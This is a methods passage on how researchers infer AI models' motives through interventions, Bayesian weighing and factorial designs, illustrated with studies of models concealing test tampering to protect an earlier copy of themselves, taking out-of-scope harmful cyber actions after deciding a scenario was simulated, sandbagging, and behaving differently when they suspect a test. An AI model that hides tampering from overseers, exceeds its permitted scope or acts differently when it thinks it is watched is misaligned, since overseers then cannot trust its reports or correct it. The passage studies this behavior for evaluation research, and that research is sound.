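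## Combining interventions and weighing the results

A single edit usually counts against one explanation but not the others. The delivery robot's prediction table shows that telling the robot dock A is open can't separate the goal explanation from the skill explanation, and removing the ramp can't separate goal from belief. An experimenter therefore needs several edits and a way to combine their results.

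Bayes' rule provides one. The experimenter gives each explanation a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the probability that the explanation assigned to what the robot then did. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities, called posteriors:

P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) / sum of the same product over all explanations

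Suppose the dispatcher initially considers goal, belief and skill equally likely. The dispatcher runs each edit once, and the robot goes to B both times. The second and third columns of the table give invented chances of that happening, and the rest follow from the rule.

| Explanation | Chance of B after the message | Chance of B without the ramp | Posterior from the message alone | Posterior from the ramp alone | Posterior from both |
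|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 76.4% |
| Belief | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.0% | 44.4% | 15.1% |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45.0% | 5.6% | 8.5% |

For the last column, the products of the two chances are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.09. These add up to 1.06, so the chance of the goal explanation is 0.81/1.06, or 76.4%. Neither edit alone gives that explanation more than an even chance. With both, it is clearly the most likely explanation, but there is still almost a one in four chance that the robot is mistaken or can't climb.

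### A message that may not arrive

The calculation takes for granted that the robot received the message. Now suppose that the message reaches the robot only half the time, and that a robot that misses it goes to B with probability 0.9 under every explanation. The goal and skill rows stay the same, but a robot with a false belief now goes to B with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The posteriors become 60.4% for goal, 32.8% for belief and 6.7% for skill. The belief explanation is now more than twice as likely as before, even though the robot did exactly the same thing. If the dispatcher asks the robot whether A is open and it truthfully answers yes, the original figures apply again. A manipulation check like this can be more useful than another run.

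Repeating the message may not help distinguish a goal from a false belief. If each message has an independent chance of arriving, a robot with a false belief will eventually receive one and go to A. But if there is a 50% chance that the robot's receiver is broken, there is at least a 50% chance that no message will get through. However many times the robot fails to respond, those runs can never favor goal over belief by more than 2 to 1.

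Evidence from several edits is stronger when the edits would not all fail together. For example, telling the robot that A is open and also letting it see the open door gives stronger evidence than sending it two messages over the same radio. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates six environments where nobody knows the true cause, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

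*If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have detected the effect, because the experiment is often at fault. The half-received message shows why this is sensible. But an investigator who blames the experiment after every disappointing result can avoid ever giving up a favorite hypothesis. It is safer to decide before the run which check will show that the edit worked.

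### When the true cause is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides 100% among only the explanations the experimenter listed, so the 76.4% for goal came partly from leaving habit out. Suppose the dispatcher had also listed habit, with the same prior as the others. A robot that drives to B out of habit would ignore both edits, so habit's product is also 0.81. The posteriors become 43.3% each for goal and habit, 8.6% for belief and 4.8% for skill.

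An experimenter can sometimes tell that an explanation is missing from the list because none of the listed ones predicted the result. If the robot parks halfway between the docks, for instance, that result might have had a chance of about 1% under all three explanations. The posteriors would still add up to 100%, so the experimenter would see the problem only in the products of prior and likelihood, before dividing by their sum. In the example there would be no such warning, because the goal explanation predicted the result well, even though the missing explanation would also have predicted it.

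The true cause may also be a combination of the listed ones. If the robot thinks A is closed and also can't climb, neither change alone will affect where it goes, so it will look just like a robot that wants B. The dispatcher can tell the two apart by making both changes at once, after which the robot that wants A should go there.

The baseline, the two single edits and the combined edit make up a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen changes. Its main advantage is that it can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one change depends on whether the experimenter has also made another. For example, the robot with two faults behaves differently only when the experimenter makes both edits.

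### The funding email

*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports an interaction of this kind in a language model. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client, a government security agency, used the company's product to watch ethnic minorities. Kimi could disclose this in the email, decline the task, or improve the email without mentioning it.

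The agent disclosed the problem in 65% of runs, as judged by another language model. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with an unremarkable legal review, it never did. They then tested possible reasons one at a time.

| What the investigators changed | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Removed the ethical content, so that the product tracked vehicles and not people | 35% |
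| Removed a sentence saying that the workflow was automated and seldom reviewed | 51% |
| Stated that investors faced no risk | 54% |
| Added an assessment that the business was lawful | 56% |
| Warned that disclosure would probably sink the company | 57% |
| Moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Removed several major factors together | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced disclosures the most, but more than half remained. Disclosures fell close to zero only when the investigators removed several reasons together.

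The 30-point drop also may not be due only to ethics. A company that tracks vehicles is less likely to cause a scandal that costs its investors money, so the edit probably weakened the financial and legal reasons too. As a manipulation check, the investigators looked at the reasons Kimi gave after the edit. Kimi no longer mentioned human rights, and mentions of ethics had fallen from 84% to 26%. This shows that the edit removed what it was meant to remove, but it doesn't rule out other effects.

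Moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosure by only six points, so the country seemed unimportant at first. The investigators then removed the ethical and legal triggers and repeated the move, both with and without a cue that the company had misrepresented its business.

| With the ethical and legal triggers removed | Cue of misrepresentation present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
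| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the cue made no difference while the company was in Myanmar, and moving the company made little difference while the cue was there. An investigator who tested only one change at a time would have dismissed both, but making them together nearly eliminated disclosure. Either the cue or the location seems to have been enough to make Kimi suspicious, much as either fault was enough to keep the robot at B.

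Some interactions appear only because effects are measured in percentage points, and a rate that starts low has little room to fall. We can check for this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving to Sweden divided the odds of disclosure by about 1.5 with the cue present (from 18/82 to 13/87) and by about 7.6 without it (from 19/81 to 3/97), so the interaction is large on either scale. It would still be good to repeat the test with other countries to find out whether Myanmar's reputation or Sweden's made the difference.

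### Who receives the email

The investigators also changed the recipient and kept the surveillance content the same.

| Recipient | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A company planning to acquire it | 56% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| The regulator that licenses it | 23% |
| Readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If Kimi had simply objected to surveillance and wanted the truth to come out, it should have told the reporter and the regulator at least as often as the investors. The investigators conclude that it was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information.

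This fits most of the table, but changing the recipient also changes what kind of act disclosure is. Telling the board about a legal problem is an ordinary part of running a company, while telling a reporter is a leak. A model that cared about confidentiality could therefore produce a similar ranking. One could separate the two explanations by comparing how often the model discloses the problem to investors who have and have not signed a confidentiality agreement. Protection predicts about the same rate for both groups, whereas confidentiality predicts a higher rate for those who signed.

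The two main findings, one pointing to ethics and the other to money, are compatible if Kimi usually needed both something seriously wrong and a reader who would suffer from not knowing. A factorial test would vary both the recipient and the ethical content. If this account is right, removing the ethical content should change emails to the board much more than emails to landlords.

### Stated reasons and causal reasons

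When required to justify each change to the email, Kimi cited investor protection and legal compliance in nearly every run where it disclosed, more often than it cited ethics. Yet stating that investors faced no risk lowered disclosure by 11 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. A model can list every consideration that supports its choice, even if it would have made the same choice without some of them.

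Kimi's answers also depended on how the investigators asked. When it had to rank five motives, it most often put human rights first and legal compliance second, which matches the experiments better. When they asked why it had told investors in particular and offered two reasons, protecting the recipient or holding the company to account, it chose protection in all 70 cases. That agrees with the recipient experiment, but it is weak evidence because the question was leading and came after the fact.

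An agent's stated belief can change more than its behavior, as the intervention on legality shows. At baseline, Kimi often assumed in its reasoning that the company was breaking the law, and in 46% of runs this assumption appeared to contribute to its decision to disclose. After reading that the business was lawful, Kimi often accepted this, but its disclosure rate fell by only nine percentage points.

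The same edit worked better in another scenario, where a government used the product to relocate people for building projects. A general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure there from 62% to 33%, while a longer assessment citing particular statutes cut it only to 46%. The investigators don't know why the vaguer statement reduced disclosure more. Evidently, a result from one scenario doesn't always hold in a similar one.

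The investigators made no edit to test whether Kimi disclosed because it thought its user would want an honest email. In that case, the disclosure would come from a belief about the task and not from a separate goal. They considered this unlikely because Kimi usually mentioned its instructions as a reason against disclosing. Adding a sentence in which the user forbids new disclosures until the lawyers have finished would test this explanation directly, though the sentence would also give Kimi an order, which is a usual difficulty with such edits.

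### The note from an earlier self

The same researchers studied a case where another party's identity mattered more than its reasons. DeepSeek R1 took a simple math test and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. Before answering, it read a note supposedly written by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had secretly swapped the original questions for trivial ones so that nobody could use the test to assess the model for autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered that it had seen nothing suspicious.

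R1 may have answered this way because it thought the question didn't cover the note. To test this, the investigators changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then almost always reported the tampering, so it understood that the question covered the note.

Its chain of thought suggested two other motives, opposition to weapons and agreement with its earlier self. The investigators kept the weapons in the scenario but changed the culprit to a whistleblowing developer. Concealment fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of the original rate, while in other models it fell by at most half. Opposition to weapons can't explain the difference, because both versions had the same weapons.

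R1 might still have been acting on a belief if it trusted a note from itself more than one from someone else. The investigators therefore counted how often its reasoning questioned whether the note was true. This happened in 12.2% of runs when the note came from its earlier self and in 16.6% when it came from the developer.

Doubt about the note could explain little of the drop in concealment. Suppose that R1 always reported the tampering when it doubted the note. It must then have concealed the tampering in 46.9/87.8, or about 53%, of the runs without doubt. With the developer, 83.4% of runs were free of doubt, so at the same rate we would expect concealment in 0.53 × 83.4%, or about 45%, of all runs, but it occurred in 7.4%. R1 may have had doubts that it did not write down, but they would have to be very common to explain the difference.

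The investigators conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. They tested this by resampling R1's reasoning and rejecting any sentence that appealed to who had written the note. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. These sentences therefore had an effect, but removing them reduced concealment only about a third as much as changing the culprit did. R1 may have responded to the author's identity without writing about it, or changing the culprit may have mattered in some other way as well.

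Part of the effect came from the line "I hope you understand why I did this" in the note. R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the investigators deleted this line or replaced it with advice to decide for itself. The replacement hardly affected the concealment rates with the developer. This is another interaction, and it makes a general drive for consistency a less convincing explanation. R1 may partly have been granting a request from someone it had reason to side with.

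The investigators then combined several culprits with several reasons for tampering. In all three models they tested, tampering for fun or out of dislike for the test's format led to little or no concealment, while tampering because of a weapons program or a threat to retire the model led to much more. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking covered more for an earlier copy of themselves, and DeepSeek v3.2 covered more for the whistleblower. The culprit v3.2 covered for most also changed with the reason, and the investigators say they would have little confidence in predicting its behavior for a new pairing of culprit and reason. Predicting new pairings is a demanding but useful test of any explanation, because it requires more than a list of past results.

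### Twelve factors at once

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as factors are added. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study separate from the institute's Mythos 5 tests, examined twelve factors with two to eight settings each. That allows more than 7 million combinations, before counting different models and tasks. Instead of testing them all, the researchers chose each factor's setting at random in every run, independently of the others. Each run then provides some evidence about all twelve factors, because when estimating the effect of one, the effects of the other eleven average out over many runs.

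The study tested 23 language models in 11 environments, for a total of 628,653 runs. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, which broadly means acting on its own in a way that people would disapprove of. For example, a model that sorted messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommended discontinuing the model. Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehavior would serve a goal.

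| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the model's instructions | Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
| A conflict between that goal and what people want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict an AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of the model's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
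| Whether the misbehavior would work | The date |
| Whether anyone can read the model's reasoning | The label on the model's reasoning |

The researchers described the results with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Adding to this sum multiplies the odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 9.5%, and a rate of 50% to about 67%. In percentage points, a change from 1% to 5% is the same size as a change from 50% to 54%, although the first is a fivefold increase.

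The analysis is Bayesian, like the dispatcher's, but it compares possible sizes of each effect instead of three explanations. It starts with a broad prior, under which most factors multiply or divide the odds by less than about three, and uses the results to narrow the range. It then gives an estimate for each factor, with a margin of uncertainty. These estimates show which factors change behavior and by how much, but an experimenter still has to work out why they do.

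### Environments tuned to produce misbehavior

In the first versions of these environments, the models usually did nothing wrong, so the researchers revised the environments until the models misbehaved. This creates a risk of what they call circular analysis. For example, someone might write a scenario in which a model faces replacement, revise it until the model misbehaves, and then delete the threat. Misbehavior will probably fall even if the model is indifferent to being replaced, because the author selected the wording for its effect when the threat was present.

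Luck alone can make a threat appear to increase misbehavior. Suppose that 20 drafts of a scenario all have a true misbehavior rate of 5%, and the author runs each draft 20 times. There is about a 79% chance that at least one draft shows a rate of 15% or more. If the author picks that draft and then removes the threat, the rate will tend to return to 5%, and the threat will appear to have at least tripled it.

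Running the chosen draft again would correct for luck, but not for wording that raises misbehavior only when combined with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on randomly chosen factor settings and models, and kept revisions that raised misbehavior on average, so that no single condition had a special advantage.

The protection is incomplete. The researchers made the settings they expected to cause trouble more common (75% of runs had a goal conflict, for example), so their revisions had more chances to suit those settings. They acknowledge this bias and think it is small. The protection also doesn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary use, because the researchers built them to produce misbehavior.

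### What a roughly even split means

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much better the regression predicted behavior with each group than with neither. If S is the improvement from the strategic factors, N the improvement from the others and T the improvement from all twelve, the strategic share is

(S − N + T) / 2T

The strategic factors' share is the average of what they add when they come first, S, and what they add when the other factors are already present, T − N, divided by the total, T. With invented values of S = 60, N = 50 and T = 100, the share is 55%.

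The strategic share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It did not clearly rise or fall with model capability. The most influential strategic factors were a stated goal and a goal conflict. Each changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI's summary of the study. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it raised misbehavior 92% of the time. Telling models not to do what people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, also had large effects.

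The figure doesn't support the conclusion that these models are about half schemers. AISI calls the size of the difference between the groups "somewhat arbitrary", because a different choice of factors could have produced another split. Järviniemi and colleagues add that they can't define "strategic" unambiguously, and that it is unclear whether half is a lot or a little.

Counting a stated goal as strategic is also a problem because the goal comes from the model's instructions, so a model that is only following instructions will respond to it too. In one environment, a manager asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The company's instructions said to put business results first, and the purchase would save the company millions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length about whether the request or the instructions took priority and whether to ask the manager before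 sending anything. The study counted its failure to send the email as unsanctioned, but the model's beliefs explain that failure at least as well as its goals do.

This environment had a large influence on the results. The recent Claude models almost never misbehaved in it without a goal conflict, and they often asked for clarification when there was one. The researchers repeated their analysis without the four environments where misbehavior was easiest to interpret as benign. In the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts then shrank greatly, and the strategic share fell. This greatly weakens the study's most consistent trend, that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict.

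In another of the four environments, the count can include failures caused by a lack of skill or care. Models had to read transcripts of other runs, look for cheating, and recommend whether to go ahead with deployment. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment despite the cheating. Many models often did not read all the transcripts, so a high rate here is little evidence that a model wanted to hide anything.

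Whether the misbehavior would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for its consequences. But the researchers often mentioned this detail only briefly, whereas they might spend several paragraphs on a goal conflict. They also had no systematic check on whether the models had noticed the detail, so the effect may have been weak because the models missed it.

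The regression also leaves out interactions. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few, such as whether a stated goal makes it matter more that misbehavior would work, and found none that were significant. They expected most interactions to be small and hard to measure. That expectation is reasonable for averages over many environments, but it could mislead someone investigating a single case. In Kimi's funding emails, the move to Sweden lowered the rate by 5 points in one version in the second table and 16 in the other, so the average drop of about 10 points describes neither well. In the few model and environment pairs that the researchers examined more closely, even a fuller version of the regression captured only about half of the variation that the settings could explain.

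AISI's summary says the results support the claim that earlier reports of misbehavior partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious, stating that the study offers no direct evidence on the deeper questions because the researchers never modeled the AI systems' goals or their beliefs about their situation. The paper's position is easier to defend, since a goal conflict could raise misbehavior by giving a model a motive, by making it unsure whom to obey, or by drawing its attention to an option it would otherwise have missed.

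A random sweep is therefore most useful for finding which factors to test more closely. In the chip environment, the next step would be to keep the goal conflict and tell the model that the company welcomes objections to purchases from any employee. A model that had been unsure whose wishes came first should now send the email. If it correctly reported the company's policy when asked but still didn't send the email, confusion would be a much less likely explanation.

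## Side effects and costs shared by all the interventions

Telling an agent about a company's policy takes one sentence. Finding out what else that sentence changed takes much longer, and the same goes for moving a coin or removing a ramp. Four problems can spoil any of these experiments:

| Problem | Example with the delivery robot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edit doesn't have the intended effect | The robot never receives the message that dock A is open | Check what a copy of the agent now believes |
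| The edit has a second effect | The robot takes the message as an order to go to A | Change the same belief in several unrelated ways |
| The scene becomes unfamiliar | The robot stops because it has never seen the dock without its ramp | Make an equally large edit that should have no effect |
| The agent thinks it is in a test | The robot notices that no trucks have arrived all day | Measure suspicion in every condition and see whether the result depends on it |

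### Checking what an edit changed

A manipulation check can itself affect the agent. In the funding email experiments in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 had to justify each change it made. Kimi ignored this requirement in its reasoning in 84% of runs, but in the others it sometimes took the requirement as a hint to disclose the surveillance or to keep quiet about it. The overall rates barely changed, so the check did little harm here. Questioning a copy of the run is still safer, as Anthropic did when it paused transcripts to ask its models questions.

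Investigators may also need to read the agent's reasoning as well as its answers. In the sandbagging test, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the one-sentence clarification and then argued for disregarding it. The investigators could see this only in its reasoning.

Experimenters often can't directly change what they care about, such as whether a model thinks its user is behaving unethically. The post therefore recommends trying several unrelated edits that should all change it, and checking whether they affect behavior in the same direction. The investigators did something like this when they told Kimi that a company's business was lawful. Disclosure fell in the scenarios about surveillance and relocating people, though by different amounts. In a third scenario, where a company looked for young adults who might start using nicotine, disclosure fell by at most 9 percentage points.

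Legality probably matters to Kimi, then, but no single number describes how much. These edits are also similar in that each adds a reassuring, official-sounding passage, so Kimi may just be responding to reassurance. A less similar edit would be a news story in which a court dismisses a case against a competitor with the same product.

An edit that should have no effect works like a placebo in a drug trial. The funding email experiments included one that turned out to be useful in this way. When the investigators warned that disclosure would seriously damage the company, Kimi disclosed in 64% of runs, compared with 65% at baseline, although it often mentioned the warning in its reasoning. Merely adding a sentence about consequences evidently doesn't disturb Kimi much. (The investigators had meant to test whether Kimi was protecting the company, so they weren't looking for a placebo.)

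Some behavior is too unstable to pass such a test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that renames the main character of a story from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. An experimenter can check whether an agent is this sensitive by first trying several harmless rewordings. If these change its rate of cheating by up to 12 points, a fall of 11 points after the real edit is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

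### When the agent suspects a test

Leading models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. These scores don't show how often suspicion affects behavior, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working.

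Suspecting a test can make an agent behave better or worse. When Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Its good behavior had apparently depended partly on this suspicion.

The opposite happened when Anthropic recreated its cybersecurity incidents in a simulation. An automated auditor, itself a language model, simulated the internet and gave each model an exercise solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

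In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything around it as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The two newer models took severe actions only after calling the environment a simulation.

Mythos 5 was wrong about this in the original incident, but the models in the simulation were right, since a language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans. The messages may also have read as if one wrote them. The simulation therefore reproduced the harmful behavior but not the mistake, and it can't show how often a model would do the same to people it had good reason to think were real.

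It is also hard to tell what the newer models' lower rates mean. If a model acts only when it thinks nothing is real, then

rate of harm = P(concludes it is a simulation) × P(acts, given that conclusion)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model reaches this conclusion in 90% of runs and acts in 91% of those, for an overall rate of 82%. A new model could lower that rate to about 32% either by reaching the conclusion in only 35% of runs and acting just as often when it does, or by reaching it in 70% of runs and acting in 46% of those. In the second case the model has become more careful, but in the first it may only be easier to fool. Anthropic reports that both probabilities were lower in its newer models, which is more encouraging than a lower overall rate alone.

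The suspicion may come partly from training. Anthropic says many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In some of these environments, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or entered made-up card numbers, correctly reasoning that nothing was real.

### Noticing a simulation and guessing what it measures

*Why Did My Model Do That?* distinguishes between a model noticing that a situation is artificial and a model guessing what the experimenters are measuring. According to the post, a model that has only noticed the simulation is less of a problem, because it has no clear way to make itself look good.

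In the funding email runs, Kimi sometimes remarked that it might be in a test, but it disclosed, refused and silently complied at nearly the same rates whether or not it did so. In the simulated cyberattacks, however, noticing the simulation was enough to cause a problem, because a model that avoids harming people has no reason to hold back when it thinks no people are involved. Noticing a test seems to matter only when the agent's reason for behaving well depends on the consequences being real.

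A model's behavior also depends on what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the chain of thought of Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it guessed that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it guessed that someone was testing its boundaries. Some of this gap may come from the requests themselves, because a more alarming request would both suggest a test of boundaries and make the model refuse.

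| What the agent concludes | How this may distort the result |
|---|---|
| Nothing here is real | It does harmful things that it would avoid in reality |
| Someone is checking whether it behaves well | It behaves better than usual |
| Someone is measuring its ability | It tries harder, cheats for a better score or sandbags |

### Measuring and reducing suspicion

The easiest check is to search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests and repeat the analysis without those runs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this after finding that models mentioned a cue more readily when it came from the user than from a tool. The difference remained without the flagged runs and grew slightly in some models. This is reassuring, but the remaining runs are no longer a random sample.

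Agents may also suspect a test without writing it down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, but a difference of 7.0% between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, 65.3% remained.

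Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open-weight models could be used to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. But how test-like a prompt looked in the activations was only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. This is partly because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of such a mention, so there was little variation to correlate with.

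Asking the agent afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the agent recognized the test while it was acting. Recognizing a test also doesn't always change behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

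An experimenter can avoid some of the agent's suspicion that it is being tested by giving it a plausible task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing company documents probably won't help much if nobody would ask for the work.

Using one model to continue another's transcript can also affect suspicion of being tested. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much it seemed like a test. The effect persisted even when they had another model rewrite the last nine messages. Restarting Mythos 5's transcript with Opus 5 may therefore change how real the situation looks as well as which model is acting.

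An experimenter who can't eliminate an agent's suspicion that it is being tested can vary that suspicion on purpose. They could run both the baseline and the edited version with and without a statement that everything is simulated. If the edit has the same effect either way, suspicion probably isn't responsible for it.

### Five principles for building an environment

Preventing confounds is usually easier than correcting for them. After building and revising more than 20 environments, Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues drew up five principles for environments where researchers can practice finding a model's motives.

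| Principle | An environment that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The cause should be uncertain | A math tutor with instructions not to reveal answers refuses to reveal one, and following instructions is the only plausible reason |
| The behavior should be surprising | Kimi warns investors about surveillance, as one would expect from a model trained to be honest |
| The user's wishes should be clear | Palisade's shutdown test leaves it unclear whether the shutdown or the math comes first |
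| Nothing should nudge the agent towards the behavior | A note from an earlier copy of a model tells it to leave a file out of its report so as to avoid retraining |
| The situation should be realistic | The number game's source code reveals where the answer is |

They suggest quick checks for most of these problems. If the model's reasoning immediately points to a single explanation, the environment may not be worth studying. If clarifying the priorities makes the behavior disappear, the user's wishes were unclear. To find nudges, they look for places where the environment offers both a bad action and a justification for it.

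It is hard to satisfy all five. The funding email is realistic and doesn't suggest what to do, but Kimi's honesty isn't very surprising. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues cite the test in which R1 concealed tampering as a good example of clear instructions. Yet the note in that test told R1 that its earlier self had hidden the tampering and explained why, which is the kind of nudge they warn about.

They also find that current models generally don't misbehave consistently unless the setup is somewhat contrived, so an environment that follows every principle may produce nothing to investigate. Uncertain causes and surprising behavior are mainly useful for practice, and someone investigating a real incident can't choose the behavior. Clear wishes, avoiding nudges and realism are good goals for almost any experiment.

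### Is there a motive to find?

There is a deeper objection to all this work. Perhaps a language model has no stable motives, only patterns of behavior that different contexts bring out. Asking what it really wants would then be like asking what a piano really wants to play. (Nobody thinks the answer is in the piano.)

The number game provides some of the best evidence for this view. Kimi K2.5 normally cheated in only 6% of runs. The investigators then had it continue from the opening paragraph of a run in which it had cheated, which dwelt on the game's rules and limits, and it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. If one paragraph can make this much difference, a single experiment may mostly show which pattern the model happened to start.

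Strong dependence on context doesn't rule out stable motives. A person may be honest at work and bluff at poker, and we can predict both if we know which situation they are in. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reviews work suggesting that the characters language models adopt correspond to stable internal representations. If so, a motive could belong to a character and reappear whenever a context brings out that character.

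The objection also doesn't change the measured effects. Removing the misleading text from the sandbagging test nearly eliminated R1's low scores, so a developer knows what to fix whether or not R1 had a lasting belief about its user. The objection does cast doubt on the inference from "it did this for a high score here" to "it wants high scores". To support that inference, an experimenter has to show that the same edit has the same effect in unrelated tasks and after different openings.

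The investigators wrote two openings for K2 Thinking, one of which led to much more cheating than the other. They could repeat both with fully reliable replies. If cheating fell close to zero after both openings, the effect of reliable replies would not depend on the opening. If it fell after only one, any explanation of why K2 Thinking cheats would have to include the opening.

### How many runs an experiment needs

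An agent that behaves differently from run to run has to be run many times. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. For Kimi's funding emails, this gives:

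| Edit | Rates to distinguish | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ethical content | 65% and 35% | 40 |
| State that investors face no risk | 65% and 54% | 310 |
| Move the company to Sweden | 65% and 59% | 1,020 |

Halving the difference between the rates in two conditions roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Scoring errors increase that number further. If a language model grades the runs and misclassifies 10% of those that show the behavior and 10% of those that don't, rates of 65% and 35% will look like 62% and 38%, and the experimenter will need about 64 runs per condition instead of 40.

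Rare behavior is even harder to measure. An agent that misbehaves in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without misbehaving (0.997^1000), so a clean record over 1,000 runs doesn't rule out a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the agent would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses.

Twelve factors with two settings each make 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, so running each combination 40 times would take 163,840 runs. Choosing every setting at random for each run, as AISI did in its study of more than 600,000 runs, avoids having to test every combination. A total of 620 runs would then give each factor about 310 runs at each setting, enough to detect an average effect of around 11 points for each of the twelve factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 13 conditions of 310 runs each, or 4,030 runs in total.

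The random design is less effective at finding interactions. In Kimi's emails, the effect of moving the company to Sweden was 11 points larger without the cue of misrepresentation than with it. Detecting that gap takes about 290 runs in each of the four versions. With 100 runs in each, an experimenter would miss it about three times in five.

Testing many factors also produces false alarms. If none of twelve factors matters and the tests are independent, there is still a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Repeating the promising results with fresh runs helps identify the false alarms.

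These numbers assume that runs are independent, which is often untrue when researchers restart the same transcript over and over. Anthropic notes that repeated answers from the same point in a transcript are highly correlated, so collecting more of them adds little. Suppose an experimenter restarts ten transcripts 30 times each, and that runs from the same transcript have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of runs is then

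300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

Using more transcripts would help far more than using more restarts.

### Building, reading and reproducing

The investigators' time is often a larger burden than computing time. *Why Did My Model Do That?* warns that an edit rarely works on the first try. The investigators often found from the transcripts that the model had understood a change differently than they intended, as with the casual version of the number game. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 100 hours to read all 620 runs from a comparison of 65% with 54%.

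Most researchers therefore leave most of the reading to another model. Anthropic's team could not check all of their graders' output by hand. They had the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict in both conditions shifts both results. Comparing conditions doesn't help if the edit influences the grader, as when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled a monitor. An experimenter can hide the edited passage from the grader where possible and have people score a sample from each condition.

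Incidents outside the laboratory take much more work to study, starting with finding them. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases, so the company scanned roughly 481 million. A first pass selected 9.2 million of those for Claude to review. METR's investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend.

Each run takes 10 to 34 hours, so repeating an incident from start to finish 40 times in each of two conditions would take 800 to 2,720 hours. Running the repetitions on the open internet would also be irresponsible, because the agent might attack more real companies. They have to take place in a simulation, where the agent may notice that its environment isn't real.

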